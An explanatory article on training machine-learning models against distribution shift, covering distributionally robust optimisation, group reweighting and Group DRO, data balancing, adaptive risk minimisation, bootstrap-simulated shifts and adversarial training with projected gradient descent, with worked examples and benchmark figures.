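# Training on generated and adversarially chosen test data for robustness under distribution shift

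## What is being trained against, and how the training loop works

Machine learning models are trained on examples from particular sources, such as one hospital's patients, one power grid, or a few years of web text, and then used on data from other places or later times. Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data the model is used on, and it often makes models less accurate. One response is to train on generated or adversarially chosen test data. During training, a procedure produces inputs that resemble data the model might be used on later, usually those on which the current model performs worst, and the model trains on them. Because the future data isn't available yet, the designer has to guess the range of forms it might take, and the method depends heavily on that guess.

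In *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, Wen and Yang (2026) trained models on Californian records from 2023 and 2024 to forecast power-grid emissions. They then tested the models on other years and on grids in Texas, Queensland and the United Kingdom. On the same forecasting task, a model with ordinary training had a mean squared error of 0.018 on Californian data from 2022 and 0.095, about five times as large, on Queensland data from 2023.

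### Kinds of shift

Here x is an input, y is its label (the correct answer), and P0 is the nominal distribution, which the training data came from. A distribution over pairs (x, y) can be factored as P(x)P(y | x), which is how common each input is times how labels depend on inputs, or as P(y)P(x | y), which is how common each label is times how inputs depend on labels. The standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

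Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation from input to label stays the same. For example, a clinic may have older patients than the training hospital, while age and symptoms predict disease in the same way at both. Under label shift, the label frequencies change, but each label still produces the same sort of input. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) gives the example of two hospitals where disease rates differ but the disease presents identically. Under concept shift, the relation itself changes, so the same patient features lead to a different outcome, perhaps because doctors have revised the treatment protocol. A new hospital can have both different patients and different protocols, and a remedy for only one of these changes will not handle both.

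There is also subpopulation shift, in which the training data mix several groups and only the groups' proportions change. A doctoral thesis, *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), points out that dataset builders often don't know about the mixture, for example when a text collection combines American and British English.

Concept shift is harder to prepare for than covariate or label shift. Covariate and label shift each leave one factor fixed, which a method can exploit. Concept shift leaves no such factor to rely on, and *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) concludes that neither standard transfer learning nor conventional domain adaptation can then guarantee that a model generalises. This matters for generated data because it is much harder to know the correct diagnosis under a protocol that hasn't been written yet than to generate an unfamiliar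 patient.

### Why ordinary training gives no guarantee

Ordinary training is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction is, and the empirical risk is its average over the n training examples:

(1/n) × [ℓ(θ; x₁, y₁) + … + ℓ(θ; xₙ, yₙ)]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and ℓ for the loss. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, explains that this average is a stand-in for the risk, which is the expected loss over the whole population, here P0. With enough data and a limit on the model's complexity, a low average on the training set implies a low expected loss on fresh data from P0, but it does not imply the same for another distribution.

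If a model misclassifies every member of a group that makes up 1% of the training population, and makes no other errors, its error rate is 1%. If that group makes up half the population in use, the error rate rises to 50%. The average error on data from P0 would not reveal this, however much data was collected. A similar problem arises in language datasets for which crowd workers had to write a sentence that contradicted a given one. They often did so by inserting "not" or "never". Models trained by ERM learned to associate negation with contradiction, and the thesis reports that they fail on sentences where that association doesn't hold.

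A guarantee needs some limit on the shift. Results in this field commonly bound the error on the new distribution by the error on the old one plus a measure of the difference between the two distributions, so the bound is uninformative if that difference can be arbitrarily large. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) pursues a bound of the same form.

ERM is sometimes adequate, however. *Robust Learning under Uncertain Test Distributions* (Wen, Yu and Greiner, 2014) examines when covariate shift needs to be corrected for, and finds that this depends on the model class. Suppose the true relation is a cubic curve and the model must be a straight line. No line fits the whole curve, so the best line depends on where the test inputs fall, and a shift in the inputs hurts performance. If the true relation is nearly straight, one line fits well everywhere and the shift matters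 little. In the ideal case, where a single setting of the parameters is best at every input, ERM needs no correction for covariate shift in the long run, given some technical conditions. Wen, Yu and Greiner note that real data almost never meet this ideal.

### Two senses of uncertainty

In this subject, "uncertainty" means not knowing which distribution the test data will come from, whereas elsewhere in machine learning it usually means doubt about a single prediction, such as one about a particular scan or patient.

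Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty using three distributions: the one behind the training data, the one behind the test data, and the one the classifier has learned. Even a classifier that matched the test distribution perfectly would make mistakes because, for example, two patients with the same recorded features can have different diseases. This randomness is aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is the gap between the learned distribution and the test distribution. Distribution shift is one source of it, along with wrong modelling assumptions and too little data. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) also connects the two ideas by treating shift as uncertainty about the domain in which a model is valid.

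A model's uncertainty about its predictions does not measure distribution shift. A classifier that has learned the training distribution P0 perfectly gives exactly the right probabilities for P0, but these contain no information about how far the test distribution is from P0. Detavernier and De Bock argue that measuring this distance would require labelled test data. They suggest asking instead how far the distribution could move before a given prediction changed, which requires no test data. Distributionally robust optimisation is based on a similar hypothetical question, but it considers the expected loss over a whole distribution and is applied during training.

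*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces a related distinction to the economists Keynes and Knight, who in 1921 separated risks with known probabilities from outcomes whose probabilities are unknown. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment, people can bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls or on one with an unknown mix. Many prefer the first, even though the second might offer better odds, and the mathematics below builds in the same aversion to unknown probabilities.

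### The objective

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) replaces the average over P0 with a worst case over many distributions:

minimise over θ the maximum over P in U of E_P[ℓ(θ; x, y)]

As before, θ is the model's parameters, x an input, y its label and ℓ the loss. P is one candidate test distribution, and E_P is the average over examples from P. U is the uncertainty set (often called the "ambiguity set" in the literature), the collection of test distributions that the designer wants to prepare for. The inner maximisation finds the distribution in U with the highest expected loss for the current model. The outer minimisation chooses the parameters that make this highest loss as low as possible. Most often U is a ball around the nominal distribution P0, meaning every P whose distance from P0 is at most the radius r.

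The objective is appealing because it gives an upper bound. If the real test distribution belongs to U, the expected loss on it cannot exceed the maximum over U. If it lies outside U, the bound does not apply. The thesis on language models adds a second condition, that U must not be so pessimistic that no model does well across it. The two conditions are hard to satisfy together, because a larger set covers more possible test distributions but leaves fewer models that do well on all of them.

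*Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) describes the two extremes of the radius for one common kind of ball. At radius zero, the ball contains only the training sample, and DRO reduces to the ordinary average. At a large enough radius, the ball includes distributions that put all their weight on a single scenario. DRO then becomes classical robust optimisation, an older method that optimises for the worst individual case without using probabilities.

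### A worked example: predicting 0.1 or 0.3

Consider an outcome that is either 1 or 0. It is 1 with probability p, and p = 0.1 in training. There are no inputs, and the model consists of one number a, its prediction. The loss is the squared difference between prediction and outcome, so the expected loss is

p(1 − a)² + (1 − p)a² = p(1 − p) + (a − p)²

The first term on the right is aleatoric uncertainty, which no prediction can remove. The second is the penalty for predicting something other than p. ERM predicts 0.1, which makes the penalty zero under the training distribution.

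Now let the uncertainty set be every p from 0.1 to 0.3. The expected loss also equals a² + p(1 − 2a), which rises steadily with p whenever a is below 0.5. So for any such prediction the inner maximisation picks p = 0.3. The best reply to p = 0.3 is to predict 0.3, and that is the robust answer. (Predictions of 0.5 or more do worse still.)

| Prediction | Loss at p = 0.05 | Loss at p = 0.1 (training) | Loss at p = 0.3 |
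|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ERM) | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 (robust) | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.21 |

The robust answer's loss is 0.04 higher than ERM's in training and 0.04 lower if p rises to 0.3. The two predictions have equal loss at p = 0.2, so ERM does better over half the range even inside the set. If p falls instead, protecting against a rise only adds loss, and at p = 0.05 the robust answer has more than twice the loss of ERM.

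Enlarging the set to include 0.05 would not help. If the set runs from 0 to 0.3, the worst case and the robust answer are both still 0.3, because the objective depends only on the highest loss. Enlarging the set upwards is worse. If p can be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, the robust prediction is 0.5, which has a loss of 0.25 whatever happens but is useless as a forecast. In this example the drop in accuracy on P0 follows from the arithmetic, but its causes in large models are disputed.

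### Two ways to measure distance

To draw a ball around P0 one needs a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Two measures recur throughout the literature.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of P from P0 measures how much more surprising data from P would be, on average, to someone who expected P0 than to someone who expected P. It is the average, under P, of the logarithm of each outcome's probability under P divided by its probability under P0. If the two distributions are pictured as piles of sand, the Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of sand times the distance it moves. Other versions raise the distance to a power. A Wasserstein ball around P0 can include distributions that produce inputs impossible under P0, because moving a little sand onto bare ground takes a finite amount of work. A KL ball excludes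 these distributions because their divergence from P0 is infinite.

The difference between KL and Wasserstein balls does not show in the example above, because both outcomes are already possible in training. A KL radius of about 0.154 and a Wasserstein radius of 0.2 both give the set from 0 to 0.3. The difference does show with real data, where the ball is usually centred on the training sample itself, so a KL ball contains only reweighted versions of examples already collected. KL divergence is also not symmetric. After swapping P0 and P, new inputs no longer make it infinite, and Wen and Yang use this in their generative method.

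*Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) found in numerical tests that the Wasserstein distance produced more realistic-looking worst-case distributions than a relative of KL divergence did. However, Wen and Yang argue that exact solutions are hard to compute and that the usual approximations let in many distributions that bear little resemblance to the nominal one. The Wasserstein distance also requires a distance between individual inputs, which is fairly easy to define for pixel values but much harder for sentences.

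A greater distance does not always mean a harder test. In the electricity data, Queensland in 2021 was further from the training set than Queensland in 2023, with Wasserstein distances of 0.31 and 0.20, yet the ordinary model's error was lower in 2021 (0.070) than in 2023 (0.095). The radius limits how far the data may move, but how much that movement raises the error also depends on the model.

### The loop

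Practical methods rarely solve the min-max problem in one go. They work through five steps, and repeat the middle three many times.

1. Define the uncertainty set. The designer may use a ball around P0, a list of known groups (as in Group DRO), a limit on how far each input may move (as in adversarial training), or the range of a generative model or simulator. Some methods never write the set down, in which case it consists of whatever their search procedure can produce.
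2. Find hard cases. With the model held fixed, search the set for inputs or distributions on which its loss is high. The search is usually approximate, and this weakens the guarantee: if it misses the true worst case, the loss it reports is too low and no longer bounds the loss on every distribution in the set.
3. Attach labels. A reweighted example keeps its label, and a slightly altered one usually inherits the label of the original. A wholly new input has to get one from the generator, a simulator, another model or a person. Labels that follow the old relation between input and label cannot prepare a model for concept shift, however strange the inputs are.
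4. Update the model. Change the parameters so as to lower the loss on the hard cases, often mixed with ordinary training data. The new model has different weaknesses, so the search starts again.
5. Choose the final model. Training produces many versions, at several radii and after different numbers of updates, and someone has to pick one. If the choice rests only on accuracy under P0, it can undo much of the work of the other steps.

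The clinical method of Wen and colleagues has one of the simplest full training loops. Clinicians who adopt a prognostic model often do not know whether their patients resemble the training population, and may have only a rough idea of how age or the ratio of men to women will differ. The uncertainty set can therefore consist of reweightings of the training patients by group, with a cap on the weights and an average weight of one. Each iteration solves a linear programme exactly to find the worst weights for the current model, then updates the model to lower the reweighted loss. The labels stay the same because the method only reweights existing patients.

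### Test-like data and the test set

Training on generated data that resemble a possible test set is different from training on the real test set, which measures performance on unseen data only while it remains unseen. A model trained on the test questions and answers can score well from memory, and its score is then weak evidence of how it will perform at another hospital or in a later year. Designers generate cases from what they already know or assume, so the real test set stays unseen and can still show that their assumptions were wrong.

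Training may use unlabelled inputs from the new setting when they are available, such as the records of a clinic's current patients before their outcomes are known. This is usually called domain adaptation. Wen and colleagues use such inputs to shrink the uncertainty set by requiring the reweighted training patients to match the new patients in their average features. They advise against enforcing the match strictly, since a small sample may not represent the population it came from. The designer may not use the test labels, even indirectly, whether by picking the radius that gives the best test score or by training the generator on the labelled test examples.

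## Reweighting and resampling the examples already collected

The simplest inner maximisation creates no new inputs and only changes how much each training example counts. Wen and colleagues describe it as a game in which a learner chooses the parameters θ and an adversary chooses a weight w(x) for every input. The learner tries to lower, and the adversary to raise, the weighted average loss

(1/n) × [w(x₁)ℓ(θ; x₁, y₁) + … + w(xₙ)ℓ(θ; xₙ, yₙ)]

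The game covers covariate shift because the weight depends only on the input. The adversary builds its weights from simple pieces. A piece can cover a known group, such as all female patients, or be a bell-shaped bump centred on one example. Narrower bumps make the adversary stronger because they let it concentrate on small regions.

Wen and colleagues use the game to check whether reweighting could help at all. They train one model by ERM and another against the adversary, then compare the two models' worst-case weighted losses. When one model is best under every weighting, ERM needs no correction in the long run, so the two losses should match. A gap therefore means that different weightings call for different models. (Matching losses don't strictly prove the opposite, but the exceptions are contrived and none came up in the experiments.)

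With linear models, the gap was statistically significant for only two of ten datasets, one on liver disorders and one on the fuel consumption of cars from different cities. Reweighting towards the test inputs lowered the test loss on these two. Where the linear model already did well, reweighting made no significant difference, and noise sometimes made the result worse. Switching to a more flexible model shrank the gap enough that it was no longer significant, so improving the model can be an alternative to reweighting the data.

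### Weights that follow the loss

The adversary can also set its weights directly from the losses. Let pᵢ be the share of example or group i under P0, ℓᵢ its loss and qᵢ its share after reweighting. The adversary wants the largest possible sum of qᵢℓᵢ while the KL divergence of q from p stays within the radius. Introducing a multiplier τ for that limit and setting the derivatives to zero gives

qᵢ = pᵢ exp(ℓᵢ/τ) / [p₁ exp(ℓ₁/τ) + p₂ exp(ℓ₂/τ) + …]

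The multiplier τ is usually called the temperature. A small radius corresponds to a high temperature, which keeps the weights close to the original shares. As the temperature falls, weight moves to whatever has the highest loss.

Suppose a common group makes up 0.95 of the data and has a loss of 0.1, while a rare group makes up 0.05 and has a loss of 2.0. The ordinary average loss is 0.195. Reweighting at temperature 1 multiplies the common group's share by exp(0.1) ≈ 1.105 and the rare group's by exp(2) ≈ 7.389. After rescaling, the weights are about 0.74 and 0.26, which give an average loss of about 0.59. This is the highest average loss within a KL ball of radius 0.244 around the original shares.

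Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a simpler rule that averages the loss over the worst fraction of cases. If every case in a group has the same loss, the worst 20% here consists of the whole rare group plus enough of the common group to make up 15% of all cases, and its mean loss is 0.575.

| Weighting | Common group | Rare group | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.195 |
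| KL, temperature 5 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| KL, temperature 1 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| KL, temperature 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.43 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.575 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 0 | 1 | 2.0 |

The weights change which updates improve the objective. Suppose an update halves the rare group's loss to 1.0 but doubles the common group's to 0.2. The ordinary average, which ERM minimizes, rises from 0.195 to 0.24, but the robust objective falls from 0.59 to 0.41 with the KL radius held at 0.244.

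*Generalization Bounds with Minimal Dependency on Hypothesis Class via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zeng and Lam, 2021) reviews the result that CVaR is a form of DRO. For the worst fraction α, its uncertainty set contains every reweighting that multiplies no example's share by more than 1/α. Wen and colleagues' cap on the weights has the same effect. If the adversary's pieces are separate groups, a cap of 5 gives the mean loss over the worst fifth of the population, ranked by group loss.

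For a small radius, the worst-case loss over a KL ball is roughly the mean loss plus a multiple of the standard deviation of the losses. In the example, this approximation gives 0.233 at temperature 5, where the exact value is 0.236, but 0.48 at temperature 1, where the exact value is 0.59. A small KL ball therefore mostly penalises uneven losses, while a large one concentrates on the worst cases.

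That concentration is risky when the adversary can weight single examples. Wen and colleagues mention a cancer patient whose tumour disappears on its own. Even a good model has a high loss on that patient or on a mislabelled example, but a future clinic is unlikely to be full of such cases.

### Group DRO

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, restrict the adversary to groups that the designer defines in advance. The uncertainty set contains every mixture of these groups. Since the expected loss of a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, the worst mixture consists of a single group, and the objective is the highest group loss. In the example above, the objective would be 2.0, however rare the second group was.

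The main benchmark, Waterbirds, consists of bird photographs pasted onto water or land backgrounds, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In training, waterbirds mostly appear on water and landbirds on land, so a model can classify most images correctly from the background alone. Bird type and background define four groups, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images.

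Training works as follows:

1. Assign each training example to a group, and give every group a starting weight.
2. Draw examples from a group and compute the model's loss on them.
3. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size, then rescale all the weights so that they sum to one.
4. Update θ to lower the loss on those examples, with a step proportional to the group's new weight, and return to step 2.

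Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 and have losses of 0.1 and 2.0. With η = 0.1, one update for each group moves the weights to about 0.45 and 0.55. If the losses stayed the same, the second weight would reach 0.87 after ten rounds. In practice the model improves on the second group, so the weights move more slowly. An earlier algorithm picked the worst group at every step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. Their version takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

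The first results for Group DRO were mostly disappointing. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned large pre-trained networks until they fitted almost every training example. On CelebA, where the model must recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities and few of the men are blond, ERM and Group DRO both had a worst-group test accuracy of 41.1%. On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs with the link between negation and contradiction described earlier, ERM reached 65.7% and Group DRO 66.4%. Waterbirds was an exception, with 60.0% for ERM and 76.9% for Group DRO, although the paper's text describes the two methods as performing similarly.

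The reason is that if the loss is close to zero on every training example, it is close to zero in every group, and the adversary cannot make the average large by changing the weights. The errors appear only on new examples. A network that has memorised 56 waterbirds on land may still misclassify a new one.

Regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data, restores the difference between the groups. Sagawa and colleagues tried a much stronger L2 penalty, which discourages large parameter values, setting it to 10,000 times the usual strength on Waterbirds. In separate experiments, they stopped training early.

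| Waterbirds test accuracy (%) | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default regularisation | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Strong L2 penalty | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| Early stopping | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |

Under these limits a model cannot fit every training example, so the training objective determines which ones it gets wrong. Regularisation alone made ERM much worse on the rare group. With the strong penalty, ERM classified 35.7% of its worst training group correctly, while Group DRO reached 97.5%.

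Small groups still had a larger gap between training and test accuracy, 15.4 percentage points for the smallest group against 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore gave small groups more weight in training by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a tuned constant. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

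On Waterbirds, after a wider search over settings, fixed weights that make every group count equally gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.0%, close to Group DRO's 91.4% and far above ERM's 63.7%. On MultiNLI, they gave 64.8%, slightly below ERM's 66.4% and well below Group DRO's 77.7%. For convex losses, some fixed set of weights always reproduces the Group DRO solution. This is not guaranteed for neural networks, and Sagawa and colleagues construct a small example in which every fixed weighting leads to a worst-case loss of 1.0, although a solution with a worst-case loss of 0.6 exists.

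### Why weights fade in networks that fit all the data

Memorisation causes trouble for any kind of reweighting. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a range of networks with different weights on the examples. The weights had an effect early in training, but it shrank with further training if the network could separate the classes in the training data. An L2 penalty restored some of the effect, but dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) did not. Byrd and Lipton call the penalty an awkward remedy because nobody knows how much of it corresponds to a desired set of weights.

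The effect of the weights fades because of the shape of the cross-entropy loss, which is used for most classifiers. An example's margin, m, is how far it falls on the correct side of the decision boundary. For a large margin, the loss is about exp(−m), so multiplying it by a weight of 20 has the same effect as reducing the margin by log 20, or about 3. When a network can separate the classes, training keeps increasing the margins, and a fixed difference of 3 eventually becomes negligible.

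Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, formally explain this behaviour by analysing the solutions that gradient descent tends towards. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) extends the objection to weights that change during training, as they do in Group DRO. It proves that, under certain conditions, gradient descent still drives a linear model's training loss to zero when the example weights converge to positive values.

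Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, reply that the problem comes from the loss rather than the size of the network. They use losses that fall polynomially with the margin m. If the loss is 1/m, for example, a weight of 20 raises it to 20/m, which is the loss at a margin 20 times smaller, and that ratio stays the same as margins grow. Their theory covers linear models with more parameters than examples, and it shows an advantage for such losses under label shift. This narrows the objection to reweighted training that uses cross-entropy and runs for a long time, as most classifier training does.

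### Balancing the groups by discarding data

Discarding examples from the larger groups until all groups are the same size can move a network's decision boundary even without regularisation. Reweighting may not, because it keeps every example, and a network that fits them all can end up with the same boundary as it would without weights. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that, for a maximum-margin linear classifier, balancing the groups by discarding examples can lower the worst-group error when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common.

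In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared the options on four benchmarks. They tested each method with 50 random combinations of settings and ran each combination five times. The task in the fourth benchmark, CivilComments, is to classify online comments as toxic or not, and the groups depend on whether a comment mentions an identity such as a religion.

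| Worst-group test accuracy (%) | ERM | Equal weight per group | Discarding to equal size | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 85.5 | 87.6 | 89.1 | 87.1 |
| CelebA | 79.7 | 84.3 | 85.6 | 86.9 |
| MultiNLI | 67.6 | 69.6 | 68.9 | 78.0 |
| CivilComments | 61.3 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 69.9 |

Outside MultiNLI, the differences between the three methods that use group labels were not statistically significant. Discarding data was about seven times faster than Group DRO per pass through the data. It leaves only 224 images on Waterbirds, 56 from each group, which suggests that the benchmark is fairly easy for a pre-trained network. ERM reached 85.5% on Waterbirds, more than 20 points above the figure that Sagawa and colleagues reported after their own search, so much of Group DRO's apparent lead on this dataset may depend on how well the ERM baseline was tuned.

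Balancing is a poor fit for MultiNLI. Negation words appear in only a small part of the data, so the misleading pattern they create is mild, but cutting the groups to equal size would leave about 9,000 of some 206,000 examples. Group DRO can address the pattern without discarding most of the data.

Idrissi and colleagues also trained models using each method with weak regularisation and no early stopping. Worst-group accuracy, averaged over the benchmarks, fell by 10.3 points for Group DRO and 12 for equal weights, but by only 1.5 for discarding data. This supports the explanation that the effect of weights fades as training continues. The best equal-weight model on CelebA stopped after about three passes and had seen only 44% of the examples in the large groups, so early stopping may make reweighting work like discarding data.

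All of these figures depend on group labels in the validation data, which Idrissi and colleagues used to choose the final model. When they chose by average accuracy instead, every method lost between 10 and 24 points. Just Train Twice needs no group labels in training. It trains a model briefly, then repeats the examples the model got wrong in a second round of training. It averaged 74.1%, barely above ERM's 73.5%, and still needed group labels to choose the model.

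### Training a model to adapt to sampled groups

Group DRO trains a single fixed model to handle any mixture of the training groups, but a new user of a handwriting recogniser may not belong to any of those groups. *Adaptive Risk Minimization* (Zhang, Marklund and colleagues, 2020) uses the training groups to simulate the arrival of new users, and trains a model to adapt to each one. In the paper's example, a character could be either a "2" with a loop or an "a". The model can use unlabelled characters by the same writer to tell which it is. If the writer's other 2s have no loops, the character is probably an "a".

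At each step, the procedure picks one training group at random and draws a batch of examples from it. An adaptation step changes the model using only the inputs. The procedure then uses the labels to measure the adapted model's loss, and updates the model to reduce that loss, along with the adaptation step if it has its own parameters. In use, the model adapts in the same way to a batch of unlabelled inputs. The method samples groups evenly and minimises the average loss after adaptation, so there is no adversary. *Adapting on the fly to test time distribution shift* (Zhang, 2020) recommends matching the simulated shifts to those that seem likely, for example by drawing each batch from a single writer if new writers are the concern.

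The simplest version builds on batch normalisation, a network component that rescales internal signals by their mean and variance. The method computes these statistics from a single writer's batch during training and recomputes them for each new writer. On handwriting from 35 writers not seen in training, ERM was 62.9% accurate on the worst writer. Recomputing the statistics without training on single-writer batches raised this to 66.9%, and adding that training raised it to 72.6%. Average accuracy rose from 80.1% with ERM to 85.7% with the full method.

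Group DRO reached only 58.1% on the worst writer, below ERM. On rotated digits, where the test rotations had also appeared in training, it beat ERM by 79.3% to 74.3%. One would expect this, because Group DRO's uncertainty set contains mixtures of known groups and offers no guarantee for a new one. The adaptive method also has an advantage in this comparison because it sees a batch of test inputs, which Group DRO doesn't use. Such a batch helps only if the inputs carry information about how labels depend on them. If two writers' pages look identical but the writers mean different things by the same mark, unlabelled pages cannot distinguish the writers.

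### Small bootstrap samples as simulated shifts

Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, simulate shifts without recorded groups by drawing small random samples with replacement from the training data. Statisticians normally use this procedure, the bootstrap, because large samples resemble the original data. Small samples often differ from it, and Slavutsky and Blei use those differences as the simulated shifts.

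If a group makes up 5% of the data, about 36% of samples of 20 will contain no member of the group, and about 8% will contain three or more, at least triple its original share. Only about one sample in 390 will give the group a share of 25% or more, whereas the KL adversary reached about 26% at temperature 1 in a single calculation. Slavutsky and Blei prove that, with enough samples, at least one will probably be close to the true test distribution, but the number needed can grow exponentially as the match becomes closer.

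Slavutsky and Blei's method, VIDS, aims to improve a model's estimates of its own uncertainty. A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over its parameters, and the spread of the resulting predictions indicates how uncertain the model is. Normally this distribution depends only on the training data. In VIDS it also depends on the new input, so uncertainty can grow when the input is unusual. A second network learns to produce the right distribution for each new input, which requires examples of shifted inputs. These come from synthetic environments, each of which supplies a training sample and a small test sample. The objective adds up the results over all environments and penalises variation between them, since nobody knows which environment will resemble future data.

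In one simulation, training inputs ranged from 0 to 0.5 and test inputs from 0 to 1. VIDS had a root-mean-square error of 0.068, against 0.081 for the best of three competing methods. In another, the training data lacked the middle of the input range. VIDS matched the best competitor's 90% accuracy and had a lower calibration error (the mismatch between stated confidence and actual accuracy), 0.011 against 0.018. It was also the most accurate method in six image experiments, three with corrupted photographs and three with reversed proportions of a facial attribute, and had the lowest average error on three small regression datasets.

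The evidence for better uncertainty estimates is weaker than this list suggests. The comparisons on real data report accuracy or prediction error, so the direct evidence about uncertainty comes from the two simulations. The competing methods also differ from VIDS in more than the bootstrap samples, so it is hard to tell how much the samples contributed.

### Inputs outside the data

Slavutsky and Blei's proof divides the inputs into bins and assumes that every bin that can occur at test time also occurs in the training data. All the methods in this section face the same limit in training, because reweighting cannot give weight to an input that nobody collected. Suppose 10% of the inputs in deployment come from a region without training examples, and the model's average loss there is 5. That region adds 0.5 to the expected loss, and no reweighting of the training data would have revealed it.

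Group labels do not add new inputs to the training data. Group DRO can make the 56 waterbirds on land count as much as all the other images together, but they are still the same 56 birds on the same backgrounds. Adaptive risk minimisation uses new inputs at deployment, but it learns how to adapt from the writers in the training data. Covering other inputs during training requires making them, by altering existing examples, generating new waterbird images or searching over the distributions that a generative model can produce.

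## Moving each training example to a harder one

The simplest way to make new inputs is to alter existing ones slightly, in whatever direction raises the current model's loss. Training on these altered inputs is called adversarial training. Researchers developed it as a defence against attackers, who can make a classifier mislabel an image by changing it too little for a person to notice. Later work allowed larger changes, in the hope of preparing models for shifts that involve no attacker, such as a new camera or different weather.

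### Adversarial training with projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that most later work builds on. Its objective is

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) from P0 of [the maximum over δ of ℓ(θ; x + δ, y)]

Here δ is the perturbation, and each of its coordinates has magnitude at most ε. For an image, a coordinate is one colour value of one pixel. The maximum is inside the average, so each example gets its own worst perturbation. The label y stays the same because the change is assumed to be too small to alter the right answer.

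A linear classifier with weights (2, −1) predicts the label +1 when 2x₁ − x₂ is positive. The input (0.5, 0.2) has the label +1, and its margin is 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8. If each coordinate can move by at most ε = 0.1, the worst perturbation is (−0.1, +0.1), because lowering x₁ and raising x₂ both reduce the margin. It moves the input to (0.4, 0.3) and cuts the margin to 0.5. In general, the worst perturbation reduces a linear classifier's margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which here is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3.

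Training on the perturbed input changes which weights are best. The weights (1.6, 0) and (2, −1) both give the original example a margin of 0.8, so their ordinary loss is the same. Under the worst perturbation, (1.6, 0) has the larger margin, 0.64 compared with 0.5, because its absolute values add up to 1.6 instead of 3.

The effect grows with the number of coordinates. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, each between 0 and 1. If the weights have an average size of 0.01, changing every value by only 0.03 can move the margin by about 0.92.

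For a linear model, a single step in the direction of the gradient's sign finds the worst perturbation. This one-step attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). In a neural network the gradient changes as the input moves, so one long step can miss the worst point. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps instead, and training with it works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of training examples, and pick a random starting point within the limit around each one.
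2. With θ fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.
3. Move every coordinate by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a coordinate is now further than ε from its original value, bring it back to the limit. This is the projection. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.
5. Update θ to lower the loss on the perturbed inputs, with their original labels, and return to step 1.

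In the linear example, suppose the search starts at a random offset of (+0.03, −0.05) and takes steps of 0.04. After three steps the offset is (−0.09, +0.07). The fourth step overshoots to (−0.13, +0.11), and the projection brings it back to (−0.1, +0.1).

Step 5 treats the perturbed input as fixed, although the worst perturbation would change if θ changed. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth losses. Moving the input slightly from a maximum has no first-order effect on the loss, so the gradient in θ at the worst input is also the gradient of the worst-case loss. The theorem doesn't strictly cover these networks, which aren't differentiable everywhere, or a search that only comes close to the maximum. Still, the loss on perturbed training images fell steadily in the experiments.

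Mądry and colleagues also checked whether the search gets stuck at poor solutions. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The searches ended far apart, but their final losses were almost the same. They therefore conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find perturbations with much higher loss, though they granted that isolated ones might exist.

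They trained one network on MNIST, a set of greyscale images of handwritten digits, and another on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The limit was 0.3 for MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and 8 for CIFAR-10, where they run from 0 to 255.

| Attack at test time | MNIST accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8 | 87.3 |
| FGSM | 95.6 | 56.1 |
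| PGD with as many steps as in training (40 and 7) | 93.2 | 50.0 |
| Longer PGD (100 steps with 20 restarts, and 20 steps) | 89.3 | 45.8 |

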